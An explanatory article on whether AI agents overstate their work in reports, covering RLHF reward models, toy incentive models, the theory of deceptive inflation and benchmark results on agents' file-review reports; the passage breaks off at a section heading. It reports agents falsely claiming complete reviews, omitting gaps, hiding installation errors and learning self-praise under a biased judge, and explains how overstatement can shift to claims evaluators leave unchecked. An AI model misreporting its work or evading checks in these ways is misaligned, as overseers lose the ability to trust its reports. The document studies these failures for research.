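# Do AI models overstate their work by as much as evaluators will accept?

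## What would it mean for overstatement to be tuned to the evaluator?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, opening files and running commands, and then reports what it did. Suppose a company asks one to audit the security of its billing software by reviewing all 100 files of code and writing a one-page brief. The agent opens 60 of the files, finds two real flaws, and writes that it has reviewed the whole codebase. A manager finds the brief clear and thorough and approves it without looking at the log of the agent's actions.

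The story is invented, but its task comes from a test of commercial agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). Developers train models partly on approval like the manager's, so a model that earns approval for a false sentence may learn to write more of them.

That worry contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that models overstate their work, which researchers can test by comparing models' reports with records of the work. The second is that training on approval causes the overstatement, which requires comparing models with and without such training. The third is that the overstatement is tuned to the evaluator, meaning that its size or kind depends on what the evaluator will accept without checking. Testing this requires changing the evaluator while holding the task fixed. The first two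 claims could be true without the third, for instance if approval training made models boastful in general, whoever the evaluator was.

### How approval becomes training

Here, an evaluator is whoever or whatever judges a model's output: a paid rater, a user, or another AI model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses evaluators' judgments to change the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually limits how far this last step moves the model from its starting point.

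The standard reward model gives each response a single number, r. The predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Suppose raters who see only finished briefs prefer "I reviewed all 100 files" to "I reviewed 60 of the 100 files" in 73% of pairs. The reward model then learns to score the first sentence one point higher, regardless of how many files the agent opened.

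Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is what a person with limited time approves. The proxy reward is an automatic imitation of that person's approval. Training acts directly only on the proxy, so a rater's blind spots pass into the proxy and then into the model.

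AI judges often replace human raters, and many of them work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. Suppose the audit's rubric gives a weight of 3 to covering the whole codebase, 5 to naming the worst flaws and 2 to readability. A brief that passes every criterion scores 1.0. If the judge reads only the brief, adding an honest sentence about the 40 unread files lowers the score to 0.7, because the brief then fails the coverage criterion.

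A model can learn a judge's biases from the scores it is trained on. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response praised itself. The model learned to praise its own responses. It then scored 36.1 on a benchmark of medical answers, compared with 47.4 for a copy trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the model before either training run. Because the researchers added this bias deliberately, the result shows that a model can learn such a bias, but not how strong these biases are in the judges that companies use.

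Current practice complicates this in two ways. Developers rarely run the procedure only once. They keep updating the preference data and reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the evaluator changes during a model's development. RLHF is also now only one part of training. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, but a check on the answer may not cover the model's account of how it got there.

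### What counts as an overclaim

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions, tool calls and results during a task. An agent overclaims when it says it did or established more than this record supports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, separate claims that the record contradicts from claims that go beyond it. If an agent says "I reviewed all 100 files" and the log shows 60, the record contradicts the claim. If an agent edits a program and says the bug is gone without running anything that could show it, the claim goes beyond the record, even if the bug is in fact gone.

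An omission leaves a gap in the work unmentioned without denying it. The audit brief could list two flaws and not mention how much code the agent read. Some omissions contain only true sentences. For example, "The review covered authentication, billing and storage" is accurate if the agent opened one file from each. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes misleading true statements separately, as pragmatic distortion. For a work report, the practical test is whether a reader could learn of the gap, and a reader of that sentence could not. A report that discloses the gap is neither an overclaim nor an omission, however little work the agent did.

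The plausibility threshold is the strongest claim an evaluator will accept without checking it. It varies with the evaluator and the subject. A manager might believe that an agent read 100 files in an hour but doubt that it read them in ten seconds. A programmer who knows the codebase might doubt both claims.

An evaluator's false positive rate is the share of wrong or incomplete outputs that it accepts as good. Wen and colleagues measured it by giving people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

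| Reward model used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

So of every 100 wrong answers, evaluators accepted 41 from the original model and 65 from the first retrained model. This was not because the second group of evaluators was more careless. A false positive rate depends on both the evaluator and the outputs, and more persuasive outputs raise it. A related figure, the detection rate, is the share of false statements that a check catches. If an evaluator judges single statements and accepts every one it does not catch, the two rates add up to 100%.

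### Hallucination, sycophancy and intent

Remedies for other kinds of falsehood that models produce may not reduce overclaims. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world or a source document, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. An overclaim is about the agent's own work, and the agent in the audit was not missing any fact about the world. As Smyth and colleagues point out, the evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's records.

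Sycophancy is closer to tuned overstatement, because it also suits the output to its audience. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) require three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the response shifts towards it; and the shift reduces the response's accuracy, scrutiny or balance. An overclaim can occur without such a cue. The audit request, for example, expresses no opinion for the agent to echo. If the manager had written "I assume you got through everything?" and the agent had agreed, the reply would have been both sycophantic and an overclaim. Tuned overstatement is fitted to what the audience is ready to believe, which the audience may never have expressed.

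None of these definitions requires the model to intend to mislead. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect on the recipient's beliefs and leave the process behind it as an empirical question, since a trained reflex and a deliberate plan can produce the same sentence. The case for leaving out intent is stronger for overclaims, because comparing the report with the trajectory is enough to identify one, without any theory of the model's mind. Tuning does not require intent either. If training rewards a claim of 80 files and penalises a claim of 95, the model will drift towards 80 whether or not it represents anyone's beliefs.

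### Four explanations and what each predicts

Several processes could have produced the false sentence in the audit. They differ in what the agent would have written for a different evaluator or after doing more or less work.

Honest error means that the agent lost track of what it had read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of RLHF, defines two relevant measures: overestimation error, the amount by which an evaluator's estimate exceeds the truth, and underestimation error, the amount by which it falls short. Simple miscounting should produce both in similar amounts, with some agents reporting 57 files and others 63. A surplus of overestimates is therefore evidence against honest error, but it doesn't rule it out, because honest mistakes can also be mostly overestimates. For example, if an agent plans to read every file and then writes its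 report from the plan, any error in its count will be an overestimate.

Uniform inflation adds a similar margin to every report, whoever judges it. The claim still rises and falls with the work.

A model with a learned habit of sounding finished describes its work as complete whether or not it is. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reports full of checkmarks and long lists of finished items that play down what is missing. It tentatively attributes much of this to a jumble of habits that did well in training, based on its author's own use of two models. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such a habit could form if the training tasks took so little effort that a model always did the work it reported. Rewards would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference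 would show only once the work took more effort.

If AI models tune their overstatement to the evaluator, their claims should cluster just below the threshold at which the evaluator would find them implausible, and should shift when that threshold shifts. In Lang and colleagues' formal model, behaviour switches in this way at a point determined by how sceptical the evaluator is.

The table applies the four explanations to the audit, using invented numbers. The trusting evaluator believes any figure up to 100. The sceptical evaluator doubts any figure above 80 but does not look at the log.

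| Explanation | 60 files opened, trusting evaluator | 60 files opened, sceptical evaluator | 30 files opened, sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 57 to 63 | 57 to 63 | 27 to 33 |
| Uniform inflation (adds 15) | 75 | 75 | 45 |
| Habit of sounding finished | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuned overstatement | 100 | about 80 | about 80 |

Habit and tuning predict the same report for the trusting evaluator. Most measurements of overclaiming use one evaluator or none, so even a very high rate of false completion claims can't show whether the cause is habit or tuning. Real claims are also rarely numbers on a scale, and a model could mix all four processes.

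A model's overstatement could change with its evaluator in two ways. Its claims may shift only after developers retrain it against the new evaluator, in which case training produces the fit and the model need not represent the evaluator at all. Or they may shift without retraining, as soon as the model believes that a different evaluator is judging it. A model might adjust in the first way but not the second. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for this second kind of sensitivity by changing what a model believes its grader rewards.

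### What a stricter evaluator can change

Suppose the company now compares every claim about files with the log. The agent also often claims in its briefs that it traced each flaw through the code, and the company still does not check this. Before the change, 50 out of 100 audits contained a false claim about files and 30 contained a false claim about tracing.

One possible result is reduction, where false claims about files fall from 50 to 10 and those about tracing stay at 30 or also fall. Another is no change, which is likely if nobody has retrained the model or told it about the new check. The third is displacement, where overclaiming falls on what the evaluator checks and rises by the same amount on what it does not. In that case, false claims about files fall from 50 to 10 and those about tracing rise from 30 to 70. Anyone who measures only the claims about files sees the same improvement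 under reduction and displacement.

We can therefore tell them apart by comparing the rate of overclaiming on unchecked matters before and after the change. A fall would suggest that the model has become more accurate in general, while a rise means that overclaiming has shifted to unchecked matters. A flat rate is harder to interpret because it is also consistent with tuned overstatement. The threshold for claims about tracing has not moved, so if those claims were already just below it, they had no room to grow.

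The count must also include omissions, since a model can stop making a false statement and instead not mention the gap in its work. Smyth and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they required agents to delegate part of the work to other agents but kept the evaluator the same. Among reviews that remained incomplete, the share with explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share that either overclaimed or hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

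A stricter evaluator may also get the agent to do more of the work, and a claim to have read 100 files is no longer an overstatement if the agent has read them. This is a real improvement, but it could lower the overall rate of overstatement without changing how the agent reports unfinished work, so the comparison also needs the rate among incomplete tasks. Someone other than the evaluator has to audit the matters the evaluator doesn't check, and the findings must stay out of training, because using them in the reward would turn those matters into checked ones.

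## Why would training on approval favour claims that pass unchecked?

A large claim earns more approval than a small one if the evaluator believes both. Whether an agent gains by exaggerating then depends on how often the evaluator catches it and how large the penalty is. The toy model below illustrates this trade-off with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. They do not estimate how any real system behaves.

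### One claim and one check

Suppose an agent has done a share t of its task, so that t = 0.6 if it opened 60 of the 100 files in the billing audit. It then claims to have done a share c. The agent always earns t for a true claim. For a false claim, with c above t, it earns c if the evaluator accepts the claim and −1 if the evaluator catches it. We want to find which claim earns the agent the most on average.

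If an evaluator accepts any claim of up to 80 files and checks larger claims against the log, an agent that opened 30 files earns 0.3 for telling the truth, 0.8 for claiming 80 and −1 for claiming 81. An agent that opened 60 files earns 0.6 for the truth and the same rewards for the other two claims. Both do best by claiming 80, and only agents that opened at least 80 files do best by telling the truth. False claims therefore cluster at the threshold t, whatever its value, and the evaluator can no longer tell from a claim of 80 files how much work the agent did.

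Few evaluators draw such a sharp line. Suppose instead that suspicion grows with the size of the claim, and that the evaluator catches a false claim with probability c². The average earnings of a false claim are then

(1 − c²) × c − c² × 1 = c − c² − c³

The reward for overclaiming peaks at c = 1/3, where it equals 5/27, or about 0.19. An agent that has done a tenth of the work therefore gets more reward by claiming a third of it than by telling the truth, while an agent that has done a fifth gets more by telling the truth. If the evaluator is only a quarter as likely to catch each false claim, the peak moves to c ≈ 0.87 and the reward there rises to about 0.52.

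| Evaluator | Best false claim | Lying pays if t is below |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every claim above 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Catches false claims with probability c² | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Catches false claims with probability c²/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

A more lenient evaluator therefore gets larger exaggerations, including from agents that have done more of the work. Cundy and Gleave varied this kind of strictness in a training experiment with a lie detector. The penalty also matters, and in many scoring schemes a false claim that the judge catches just earns no points. If the penalty in the c² case were 0 instead of −1, the best false claim would rise from 0.33 to 0.58, and lying would score better on average than honesty for any agent that had done less than about 38% of the work.

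In all these cases the best false claim is the same for every agent that lies, because the evaluator reacts only to how large the claim sounds. Suppose instead that the agent lists the files it reviewed, and the evaluator picks one of the 100 files at random and looks it up in the log. The chance of catching the agent is c − t, the size of the overstatement, and no false claim does better than the truth at any t. If the evaluator does this for only half of the briefs, the best claim lies halfway between the truth and 1. An agent that opened 30 files claims 65, and one that opened 60 claims 80. These claims are still inflated, but they rise with the number of files opened. So a cluster of identical claims from agents that did different amounts of work would suggest that the evaluator judges by plausibility, although a habit of always reporting full completion would also produce one.

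### A second claim that nobody can check

The brief's other claim is the share of flaws that the agent traced through the code, which the evaluator cannot check. If approval for the two claims simply adds up, the agent gets the most approval by claiming a share of 1. Stricter checks on the file claims don't change this, so the model as it stands produces no displacement.

Displacement can occur only if the unchecked claim has room to grow, so suppose that each overstatement carries a penalty equal to 5/3 of its square. The penalty stands for anything that holds back large exaggerations, such as a reader's vague unease or earlier training in honesty. Take an agent that has done 0.3 of the reading and 0.3 of the tracing. With separate rewards for the two claims, its best overstatement is 0.3 on each, so it claims 0.6 for both. If the evaluator then starts comparing every file claim with the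 log, the file claim falls to 0.3, while the tracing claim stays at 0.6 because its reward hasn't changed.

The result is different if the two claims count towards the same approval. Suppose the evaluator approves any brief in which the two shares add up to at least 1.2, approval is worth 1, and claiming more than 1.2 earns nothing extra. The agent again starts at 0.6 and 0.6, which reaches the pass mark with the smallest loss. Once the evaluator checks the file claims, the agent can reach the pass mark only by claiming 0.9 for tracing. It loses 0.6 by doing this and gains 1 from approval, so it is still worth doing. The total overstatement is the same as before, and all of it now concerns tracing.

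Checking a model's claim about reading files can also reduce what it claims about tracing flaws. An evaluator might reason that nobody can trace flaws through code they have not opened, and so never credit a model with tracing flaws through more code than it read.

| How the evaluator awards approval | Reading and tracing claims before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each claim | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
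| For a combined total of 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.9 |
| For tracing only up to the share read | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

Displacement therefore also requires that an unchecked claim become more valuable when a checked claim shrinks. Pass marks have this effect, and so does any evaluator who is less impressed by each further claim. A page limit could have it too, since a shorter passage on the files leaves more space for the tracing. A rubric that scores each criterion separately and adds up the points does not. Overstatement can also move without any change in wording. If the check makes the agent spend its time opening files, it may trace fewer flaws, and the same sentence about tracing would then be a larger overstatement.

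### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues prove a more general result about evaluators with incomplete information. In their model, the return is the true value to the evaluator of everything that happens during a task. The evaluator sees only part of what happens, such as a log, and uses it to form beliefs about what might have happened. The evaluator then judges the agent by the observed return, which is the average return across those possibilities.

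Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if they rested on full information. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the observed return in place of the true one. Now take a policy, meaning an agent's rule for choosing actions, and average over everything it does. This gives a true performance, J, and an apparent performance, J_obs. Training maximises J_obs. The difference between the two consists of the evaluator's errors:

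J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

Two kinds of bad behaviour follow from this equation, both defined by comparison with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates it more and it appears to perform better. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less but it actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

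Their theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that RLHF considers best, where neither policy meets both criteria. Relative to the truly best policy, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, that difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Higher overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

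The theorem does not determine which of the two will occur or how severe it will be, so Lang and colleagues work through specific cases. In one, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for a working copy of CUDA, but loses 5 for a failed installation. It can add a short instruction to its command to suppress error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log.

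The condition for hiding errors depends on two quantities. The first, r, is the extra penalty that the evaluator's own values place on a hidden failure, on top of the 5 points for any failure. The second, p_H, is the evaluator's suspicion: the probability, given a log that mentions the driver but not CUDA, that the agent hid a failed installation. With probability 1 − p_H, the evaluator thinks that the agent never tried to install CUDA. After a failed installation, the two possible logs therefore look like this to the evaluator:

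- A log with the error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4.
- A log with no mention of CUDA is worth (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

The silent log looks better whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

The right-hand side is the evaluator's loss from a visible failure divided by its loss from a hidden one. If r is 0, training favours hiding errors at any level of suspicion short of certainty. If r is 5, the evaluator regards a hidden failure as twice as bad as a visible one, and a suspicion above 50% is enough to make the agent show its errors. If a hidden failure is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

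Suppose the installation works half the time, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5. Showing errors then earns 3.5 points on average and hiding them earns 3.0, but the evaluator believes hiding them earns 4.5. Lang and colleagues also trained a simple agent on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

A suspicious evaluator also penalises honest silence. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best course is then to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point, but an evaluator with p_H = 0.9 takes the resulting log for a cover-up and values it at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth only −2.5, but the evaluator still rates it higher. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail and whose main effect is to prove that it hid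 nothing.

Another case is more like an omission in a work report. The agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and by default a successful installation adds nothing to the log. An agent that skips the step therefore leaves the same log as one that completed it, without making a false statement. If the installation has an even chance of success and a long, detailed log carries a penalty of 1, RLHF selects skipping when the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success.

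The theory fits such silences better than written claims because Lang and colleagues leave the agent's own reports out of the model. What the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the computer. They also assume a single evaluator with fixed values and unlimited comparison data. Under these assumptions, they show that approval training can produce overstatement and that the outcome can depend on the evaluator's suspicion. However, the agent only switches between two actions, so it would take a further argument to show that overstatement gradually adjusts to what the evaluator will believe. The rise in accepted wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured after RLHF is more relevant to how often real models behave this way.

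The problem vanishes in the special case where the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons ideally from it, because J_obs then equals J. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would know that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always suppresses errors. A log without CUDA in it could then mean only a hidden failure, so p_H would be 1 and hiding the error would look worse than showing it for any r above 0. An ideal evaluator can still misjudge single runs, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all the runs of a policy, so a policy can't gain on average by looking better than it is.

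Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Evaluators would also have to update their knowledge as training changes the agent. If a rater learned last month how often the agent hides errors, that figure is wrong once the agent has changed, and a reward model built from last month's ratings reflects the same outdated figure. A practical approximation would be to audit the agent regularly and tell evaluators how often its silence currently conceals a failure.

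### Inflated talk among people

Economists have a similar result about people. In a classic model by Crawford and Sobel, an informed sender wants the receiver to believe a somewhat inflated figure. The receiver knows this and adjusts for it, so on average the sender deceives nobody. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) asked what happens if some receivers, such as clients of financial analysts, targets of advertising or readers of recommendation letters, simply believe what they hear.

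Let the true figure be x, and suppose the sender wants the average receiver to act as if it were x + b. A share α of the receivers takes the message m literally. The others know how senders behave and work out x correctly. The average response is then αm + (1 − α)x, and the sender gets exactly what it wants with

m = x + b/α

Suppose an agent opened 60 files and does best if evaluators believe, on average, that it opened 65, so b is 5. If all the evaluators are credulous, it claims 65. If half are, it claims 70, and if only one in five is, it claims 85. Sceptics believe it opened 60 whatever it claims, so the fewer credulous evaluators there are, the more the agent has to mislead each of them to bring the average to 65.

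This is the opposite of the audit model's result, where stricter evaluators made the best false claim smaller. Sceptics in Kartik and colleagues' model silently discount a claim, which on its own pushes claims up, whereas sceptics in the audit model penalise a false claim, which pushes claims down. Kartik and colleagues also find that a penalty for lying restrains claims. If the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration and there are no credulous receivers, the mark-up approaches b/k, so doubling k halves it. For companies that train models, this suggests that raters who privately discount reports but still rate them highly do not discourage inflation.

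The formula also complicates the comparison between uniform inflation and tuned overstatement, because every sender adds the same mark-up but the size of that mark-up depends on the audience. Kartik and colleagues point out that no receiver actually has to be credulous, as long as the sender thinks, perhaps wrongly, that one might be.

These results assume that claims have no upper limit, but an agent given 100 files can't claim to have read more than 100. With a limit, the senders with the highest true figures all send the same message, and even sophisticated receivers can't tell them apart. According to Kartik and colleagues, a credulous receiver who refuses to believe anything beyond a certain point has the same effect as such a limit. That point is a plausibility threshold, so their model and the audit model both predict that claims will bunch there.

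But bunching may not last if the evaluator responds to it. An evaluator who noticed that suspiciously many agents claimed exactly 80 files would start checking those claims. *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) analyses a receiver who can pay to find out whether a message is true. Whenever messages influence the receiver at all, senders whose true state is above some threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by imitating them. The receiver checks every message above the threshold some of the time. As in the audit model, the senders with the least to report lie, but here they make the same claims as honest senders. A tight cluster is therefore most likely when the evaluator does not adapt, as with a reward model that stays fixed during a training run.

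Psychologists have tested part of this on people. *Self-Presentation* (2013), a textbook chapter, describes a 1975 experiment by Barry Schlenker. He led participants to expect that they would do very well or very badly on a test, then had them describe their ability to an audience that either would or would not learn the result. Those who expected to do badly and knew the audience would find out rated their ability at −0.49 on average, while the other three groups averaged between 0.17 and 0.30. People who expected to fail therefore claimed high ability when they thought the claim would go unchecked.

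Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, describe the experiment's design differently, with participants receiving false scores for social sensitivity that other people either knew or did not know. They still report the same pattern. Participants' claims matched their scores when others knew the scores, and were uniformly positive when the scores were private.

How audiences respond to such claims is more relevant to RLHF, because people supply the ratings. In *Audiences' reactions to self-enhancing, self-denigrating, and accurate self-presentations* (Schlenker and Leary, 1982), participants judged imaginary people whose claims and performances varied. The textbook chapter reproduces some of the ratings. Participants who did not know how a student had performed rated the student's competence at 7.2 after a claim of high ability and 3.9 after a claim of low ability. When they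 knew that the student had done badly, they liked a student who had claimed high ability much less (2.7) than one who had admitted to low ability (5.6). The payoffs in the audit model are similar, with a large reward for a high claim that nobody can check and a penalty for one that the evidence contradicts. However, the participants were judging people, and raters may well give an AI's claims more or less credit.

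Displacement has a human precedent. Leary and Kowalski cite a 1978 study by Baumeister and Jones, in which people who had failed publicly then described themselves more favourably on traits unrelated to the failure. A later study by Baumeister found the effect mainly in people with high self-esteem. Leary and Kowalski interpret the effect as compensation for a damaged image. If they are right, the separate traits contribute to one overall impression, and displacement requires that kind of shared approval. They also mention some evidence that people who want to seem different from how they see themselves would rather leave out awkward facts than lie.

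### Why real training may miss the best claim

All these models describe where the incentives point. Actual training could stop well short of that point, or end up somewhere else.

Ratings are noisy, and false claims near the optimum earn almost the same reward. In the audit model with the lenient evaluator, the best false claim is 0.87, but any claim between 0.75 and 0.98 earns within about 0.012 of it. If these earnings were reward scores in the standard preference formula, raters would prefer a claim of 0.87 to one of 0.75 in 50.3% of pairs. Developers would need more than 25,000 comparisons of those two claims before the sampling error shrank to the size of that 0.3-point edge. Training could therefore teach an agent to exaggerate greatly without teaching it exactly how much to exaggerate. This makes a broad spread of inflated claims only weak evidence against the view that training tunes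 claims to what evaluators will accept.

A single reward model also stands in for many raters. Suppose some raters accept everything, while the others catch every false claim above 0.5. If fewer than three-quarters of the raters are trusting, the best false claim is 0.5, which is far less than most raters might have accepted. Above three-quarters, it jumps to 1, and the sceptical minority catches it every time. Either way, the claim fits the mixture of raters, and the agent would seem to have misjudged many of them individually. To fit its claims more closely to each rater, the agent would need some clue about who is judging it.

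Reinforcement learning is also limited by exploration, because it can reward only the claims a model actually makes. Suppose a model almost always reports either the true figure or full completion, and an evaluator checks every claim above 0.8. Claiming full completion earns −1 and reporting the truth earns t. Claiming 80 files would earn more, but if the model never makes that claim, training can't reinforce it, and the model learns to report the truth. If the evaluator checked nothing, the same model would learn to report full completion every time. Whether a given check produces honesty or a smaller lie can therefore depend on what the model already tends to report.

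The penalty for drifting from the starting model can also limit exaggeration. With the usual form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of one report over another by e^(gap/β), where gap is the first report's reward minus the second's and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has done 0.3 of the work and faces the lenient evaluator. Its best false claim earns a reward of 0.52 and the truth earns 0.30, so the gap is about 0.22. If the agent makes the false claim once for every 99 true reports before training, it makes it in about 8% of reports after training with β = 0.1, and in more than 99% with β = 0.02. Two companies with equally credulous raters could therefore end up with very different agents if their penalties differ in strength.

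## How often do AI agents overstate the work they have done?

AI agents often overstate their work, but the measured rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count. In a test of long file reviews, more than half of the reports either falsely claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention that it was incomplete. In a random sample of reports from ordinary coding sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. When researchers count only severe cases, the rate falls below 2%.

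### File reviews compared with the record

The billing audit is one of five tasks in OverclaimBench, a test that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. The others are a security review of a cloud system's configuration (100 files), a decision on whether payment software is ready for release (221 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team based on 519 documents. In each task, the agent has to write a one-page brief and report how it scoped its review. All five are feasible. Even the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models tested.

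Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own agent software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

For each run, a program searched the trajectory for lines that occur in only one file. If the agent or any of its subagents had seen one such line, the file counted as touched. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. This test is lenient, because an agent that saw only one such line from each file could claim a full review without being counted as overclaiming.

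Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. Out of every 100 runs, agents touched every file in 32, admitted a gap in 13, did not mention it in 19 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Gap admitted |
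|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
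| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are rounded shares of each model's incomplete reviews. A count of false statements alone would be a poor guide to honesty. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit overclaims, but it misled the reader in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews, nearly always by not mentioning the gap. Claude Opus 5 either admitted or denied the gap in every incomplete review.

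A stricter definition of a complete review would raise these rates. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs. Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

The false claims also concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as billing software that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Those that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, but they warned the reader that defects might remain.

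Agents also missed some defects they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some of its reports the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. A log of opened files cannot reveal this kind of overclaim, because the agent did open the file.

### Agents claimed completeness however little they had read

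Smyth and colleagues found that agents' claims to have completed a review did not depend on how much they had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Miscounting cannot explain this, because an agent that loses track after reading nine of 100 files would not arrive at a count of 100. Uniform inflation does not fit either, because only nearly complete reviews would then be reported as complete. The agents could still have made an honest mistake if they reported what they had planned to read instead of what they had read.

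The result fits a habit of making work sound finished, but it also fits agents overstating their work by as much as the reader will accept, because both predict the same claims when the reader is trusting. The prompts were neutral and did not vary the reader, so the experiment did not change how much overstatement would seem plausible. The labels also record the kind of claim an agent made but not its size. If some agents read 10 files and claimed to have read 80 because a higher number would seem implausible, the labels would not show it.

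The comparison also pools twelve models and five tasks, which could hide patterns within any one model or task. For example, agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review. That may be because a false claim to have checked 240 proofs seems harder to get away with, but the tasks also differ in subject, length and difficulty, which could explain the difference too.

### Delegation reduced the number of misleading reviews

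Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. In half of them, the agent had to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, and in the other half it had to do everything itself. Agents with subagents did more of the work. On average they touched 97.3% of files, compared with 86.9% for agents working alone, and they reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9%.

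With delegation, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, which reduced the share of all reviews that misled the reader from 46.0% to 30.5%. But incomplete reviews were more often misleading with delegation than without it, so a user would be less likely to learn about a gap when there was one.

The higher rate among incomplete reviews does not necessarily mean the models were more dishonest. Part of the increase comes from a change in which models left reviews incomplete. GPT-5.6-terra, which misled the reader about nearly every gap in both conditions, accounted for 22% of the incomplete reviews without delegation and 33% with it. The rate also rose within each Claude model, possibly because the lead agent did not know what its subagents had skipped. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

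Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their overclaiming rates to agents' work in general. They chose large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. If the agents recognised they were being tested and behaved better because of it, the true rates would be higher.

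### Most agents hid failures on impossible tasks

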